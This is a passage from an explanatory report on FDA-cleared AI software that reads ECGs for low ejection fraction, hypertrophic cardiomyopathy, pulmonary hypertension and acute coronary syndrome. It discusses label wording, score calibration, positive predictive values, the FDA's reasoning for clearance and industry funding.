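| Do not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient after a negative result | Anumana, Bunkerhill | Symptoms and history, but not the model's reasons |
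| Interpret the result together with the original ECG | Tempus | Visible clues, which cannot confirm or exclude a low ejection fraction |
| Apply the result jointly with clinical judgement | Anumana | No specific check |

Telling clinicians that a model is not a "stand-alone diagnostic device" is sound advice if they take it to mean that an alert should lead to an echocardiogram. Bunkerhill's label makes this explicit by requiring a confirmatory test for a final diagnosis. Without such an instruction, clinicians could think that they can verify the alert by studying the tracing more carefully.

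In its documents, Tempus describes the software as designed to extract "otherwise unavailable information" from the ECG, but instructs clinicians to interpret the result together with the original recording. The recording can show pacing or poor quality, but a normal-looking tracing is little reason to reject the alert.

Tempus's software also reports only whether its risk score reached the threshold, not how far the score was from it, which clinicians could use. The FDA's summary describes the score as uncalibrated, so printing it as a percentage would be misleading.

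Calibration can solve that problem. Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients* describes a 2025 study in which researchers converted Viz HCM's scores into probabilities. A doctor could then tell a patient that they had about a 60% chance of having the disease, instead of only that the software had flagged it. A hospital would still have to check that these probabilities are accurate for its own patients.

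A label's wording can also change while the evidence stays much the same. Anumana's 2023 label described the low ejection fraction model as an aid to "screening", while the version that FDA (2025) cleared in July 2025 is described as an aid to "earlier detection". A clinician can't tell from either phrase whether to run the model on every ECG or only on patients who already seem to be at risk, and the PPV depends heavily on that choice.

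### Is accuracy enough for clearance?

FDA justifies clearing these products by what happens after an alert. In its Viz HCM decision, it accepts that most alerts will be wrong, with a PPV of 13.7% if two in 1,000 people have the disease. It argues that follow-up tests carry little risk and that finding a disease doctors often overlook benefits patients. Patients without an alert should receive the same care as before. On this view, a company needs to show that its model is accurate and that users understand it, and requiring long trials would delay a useful and fairly safe tool.

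FDA names false negatives as the main risk and then states that the model's high specificity addresses it, which is hard to follow because the relevant measure is sensitivity. Viz HCM missed almost a third of the patients with the disease. The protection comes instead from the instruction not to use a negative result to rule out the disease, which works only if clinicians follow it.

Critics can object more broadly that accuracy in old records does not establish a benefit. Clinicians may ignore correct alerts or feel reassured by false negatives, and under the labels they are responsible for an output they cannot verify. Allgårdh and colleagues raised a similar concern about physicians who sign off on these results. The special rules for the class do not require companies to measure, after launch, how often clinicians act on alerts or how often scans confirm them.

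FDA's argument is reasonably strong for low ejection fraction. An echocardiogram is safe and can confirm or rule out the condition, and in two randomised trials clinicians who received alerts from similar models diagnosed more cases. The argument is weaker for pulmonary hypertension. At Anumana's estimated PPV of 11.5%, about eight patients would receive a false alert for each one correctly flagged. Most would have an echocardiogram first, but some would go on to have a catheter threaded into the heart, which is a more serious test. A requirement to report follow-up rates and confirmed diagnoses after launch would address many of the critics' objections without delaying clearance.

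Medicare, the public insurer that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over, decides separately whether to pay for cleared software. Funding can also come from drug companies. Viz.ai announced that Bristol Myers Squibb, which sells a drug for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, had agreed to support the deployment of Viz.ai's software. The drug company gains when doctors diagnose more people, whether or not the extra diagnoses improve patients' health.

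The argument that relies on safe follow-up is hardest to apply to Queen of Hearts, because a wrong result can lead to an unnecessary emergency procedure or delay an urgent one. Powerful Medical (2026) announced in September that FDA had granted De Novo authorization for the software, which urgently notifies clinicians of a suspected acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks. The product already had the CE mark, which a device needs for sale in the European Union.

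The announcement refers to more than 20 published studies but does not identify the one FDA based its decision on, and the model's sensitivity has varied widely between groups of patients. FDA's summary of the decision should show which patients the agency considered, how it tested users and what it requires of the new class. Those requirements will also affect other companies, which can now seek 510(k) clearance for similar software using Queen of Hearts as the predicate.
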